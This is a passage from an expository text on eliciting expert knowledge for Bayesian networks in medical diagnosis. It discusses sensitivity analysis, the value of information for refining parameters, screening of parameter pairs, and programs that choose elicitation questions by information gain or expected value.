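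The evaluation also shows that when elicitation stops because the expert lacks knowledge, it may be worth resuming later. The expert had originally said that certain clusters of cells never occur in most of the diseases. While testing the simple version, he saw small numbers of them where he had not expected any. He watched for them in his daily work for a year and then gave much better-informed probabilities, whereas another interview in the first month might have achieved nothing.

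### The cost of deciding what to refine

To calculate the losses, Heckerman and Nathwani needed a value for every combination of true disease and diagnosis, about 3,600 values. They grouped diseases with the same treatment and outlook and broke many of the values into simpler parts, but this still took about 60 hours, longer than the 40 hours of work it was meant to judge. The effort made sense because they could reuse the values for other questions about Pathfinder. A builder deciding whether to spend one more hour on one parameter has to rely on a rough estimate of the stakes.

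Computer time used to be another obstacle. Coupé and colleagues calculated that varying each parameter of a heart-defect network in steps of 0.1 would take 8,877 runs for one patient and one posterior. Using the formula for the sensitivity function reduced this to 1,473 runs, and later methods need little more than one. Varying two parameters at once still takes a lot of computer time, because the 491 parameters that could affect that patient's posterior form about 120,000 pairs, and each pair needs four to seven runs.

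Sensitivity slopes take less computation. *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks* (2013) gives a method for computing them and recommends them as a guide for elicitation, but acknowledges that they describe only small changes around the present value. Expert time is harder to save than computation, because asking for a plausible interval adds two numbers to every answer. The 738 parameters of the heart-defect network would then require 2,214 numbers.

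The choice of patients also affects the result. In the heart-defect study, replacing influential tables worked better for the five profiles that the researchers had used to find those tables than for the 36 real patients. Coupé therefore recommends a large set of cases. A parameter's value to a clinic is its average value across kinds of patient, weighted by how often each kind comes. If learning a parameter is worth 0.05 for one patient in 500 and nothing for the rest, its average value is 0.0001, less than a hundredth of the value of knowing x. A builder who tested the network only on that one patient would rank the parameter first.

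Even with the right patients, screening parameters one at a time can miss a pair that matters. In the cancer network, with x still at 0.05 and the cutoff at 0.2, this happens for a patient with headaches. Varying only the probability of metastatic cancer, or only the probability of a brain tumour given metastatic cancer, cannot lift the posterior above the cutoff, so learning just one of them is worth nothing. But if both are at the top of their intervals, the posterior is 0.259, which is high enough to treat. If each is equally likely to lie anywhere in its interval, learning both is worth about 0.001 per patient.

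That is only about a thirteenth of the value of knowing x, but a builder with many patients could still find it worth an hour. Coupé and colleagues include pairs in step 2 for this reason, and suggest asking the expert which parameters to combine if there are too many pairs. Heckerman and Jimison's method can handle any set of parameters, though the builder still has to decide which sets to try. It computes the value of learning all the parameters in a set together and compares it with the sum of their costs.

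### Choosing the next question by program

A program can also choose the questions during the interview. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to turn expert knowledge into probability distributions, describes an approach that treats the expert's answers as data. The program models how likely she is to give each answer, updates its estimate of what she knows after every reply, and uses that estimate to choose the next question.

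Much of the recent work is about eliciting arrows instead of probabilities. In *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), the program asks the expert how two variables are related. It chooses the pair with the highest expected information gain, meaning the pair for which the expert's answer should most reduce uncertainty about the graph. This favours pairs whose relationship differs between the candidate graphs over pairs that the expert would judge unreliably whichever graph was correct. In tests with simulated experts, *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) found that questions chosen for their expected information led to more accurate graphs than random questions. More reliable experts also had a larger effect on the result.

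Information gain is convenient because it can be calculated without payoffs, but for the same reason a builder can't use it to decide when to stop eliciting. Learning which half of its interval contains x always provides one bit. That bit is worth 0.0122 per patient if the cutoff is 0.2, but nothing if the cutoff is 0.24.

Other programs do use payoffs. The one in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) asks a user about her preferences, choosing the question with the highest expected value of information. It looks only one question ahead because the best sequence of questions is very difficult to compute. Such a program would make the same mistake as the builder who considers only the next interview. With the cutoff of 0.24, it would value the first question about x at zero and might never ask it. Looking two questions ahead would solve the problem for x, but the heart-defect network's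 738 parameters allow more than half a million two-question sequences. Computing the value of perfect information as well is a safeguard that takes less computation. If that value is well above the cost of several questions, the next question being worth nothing is not enough reason to stop.
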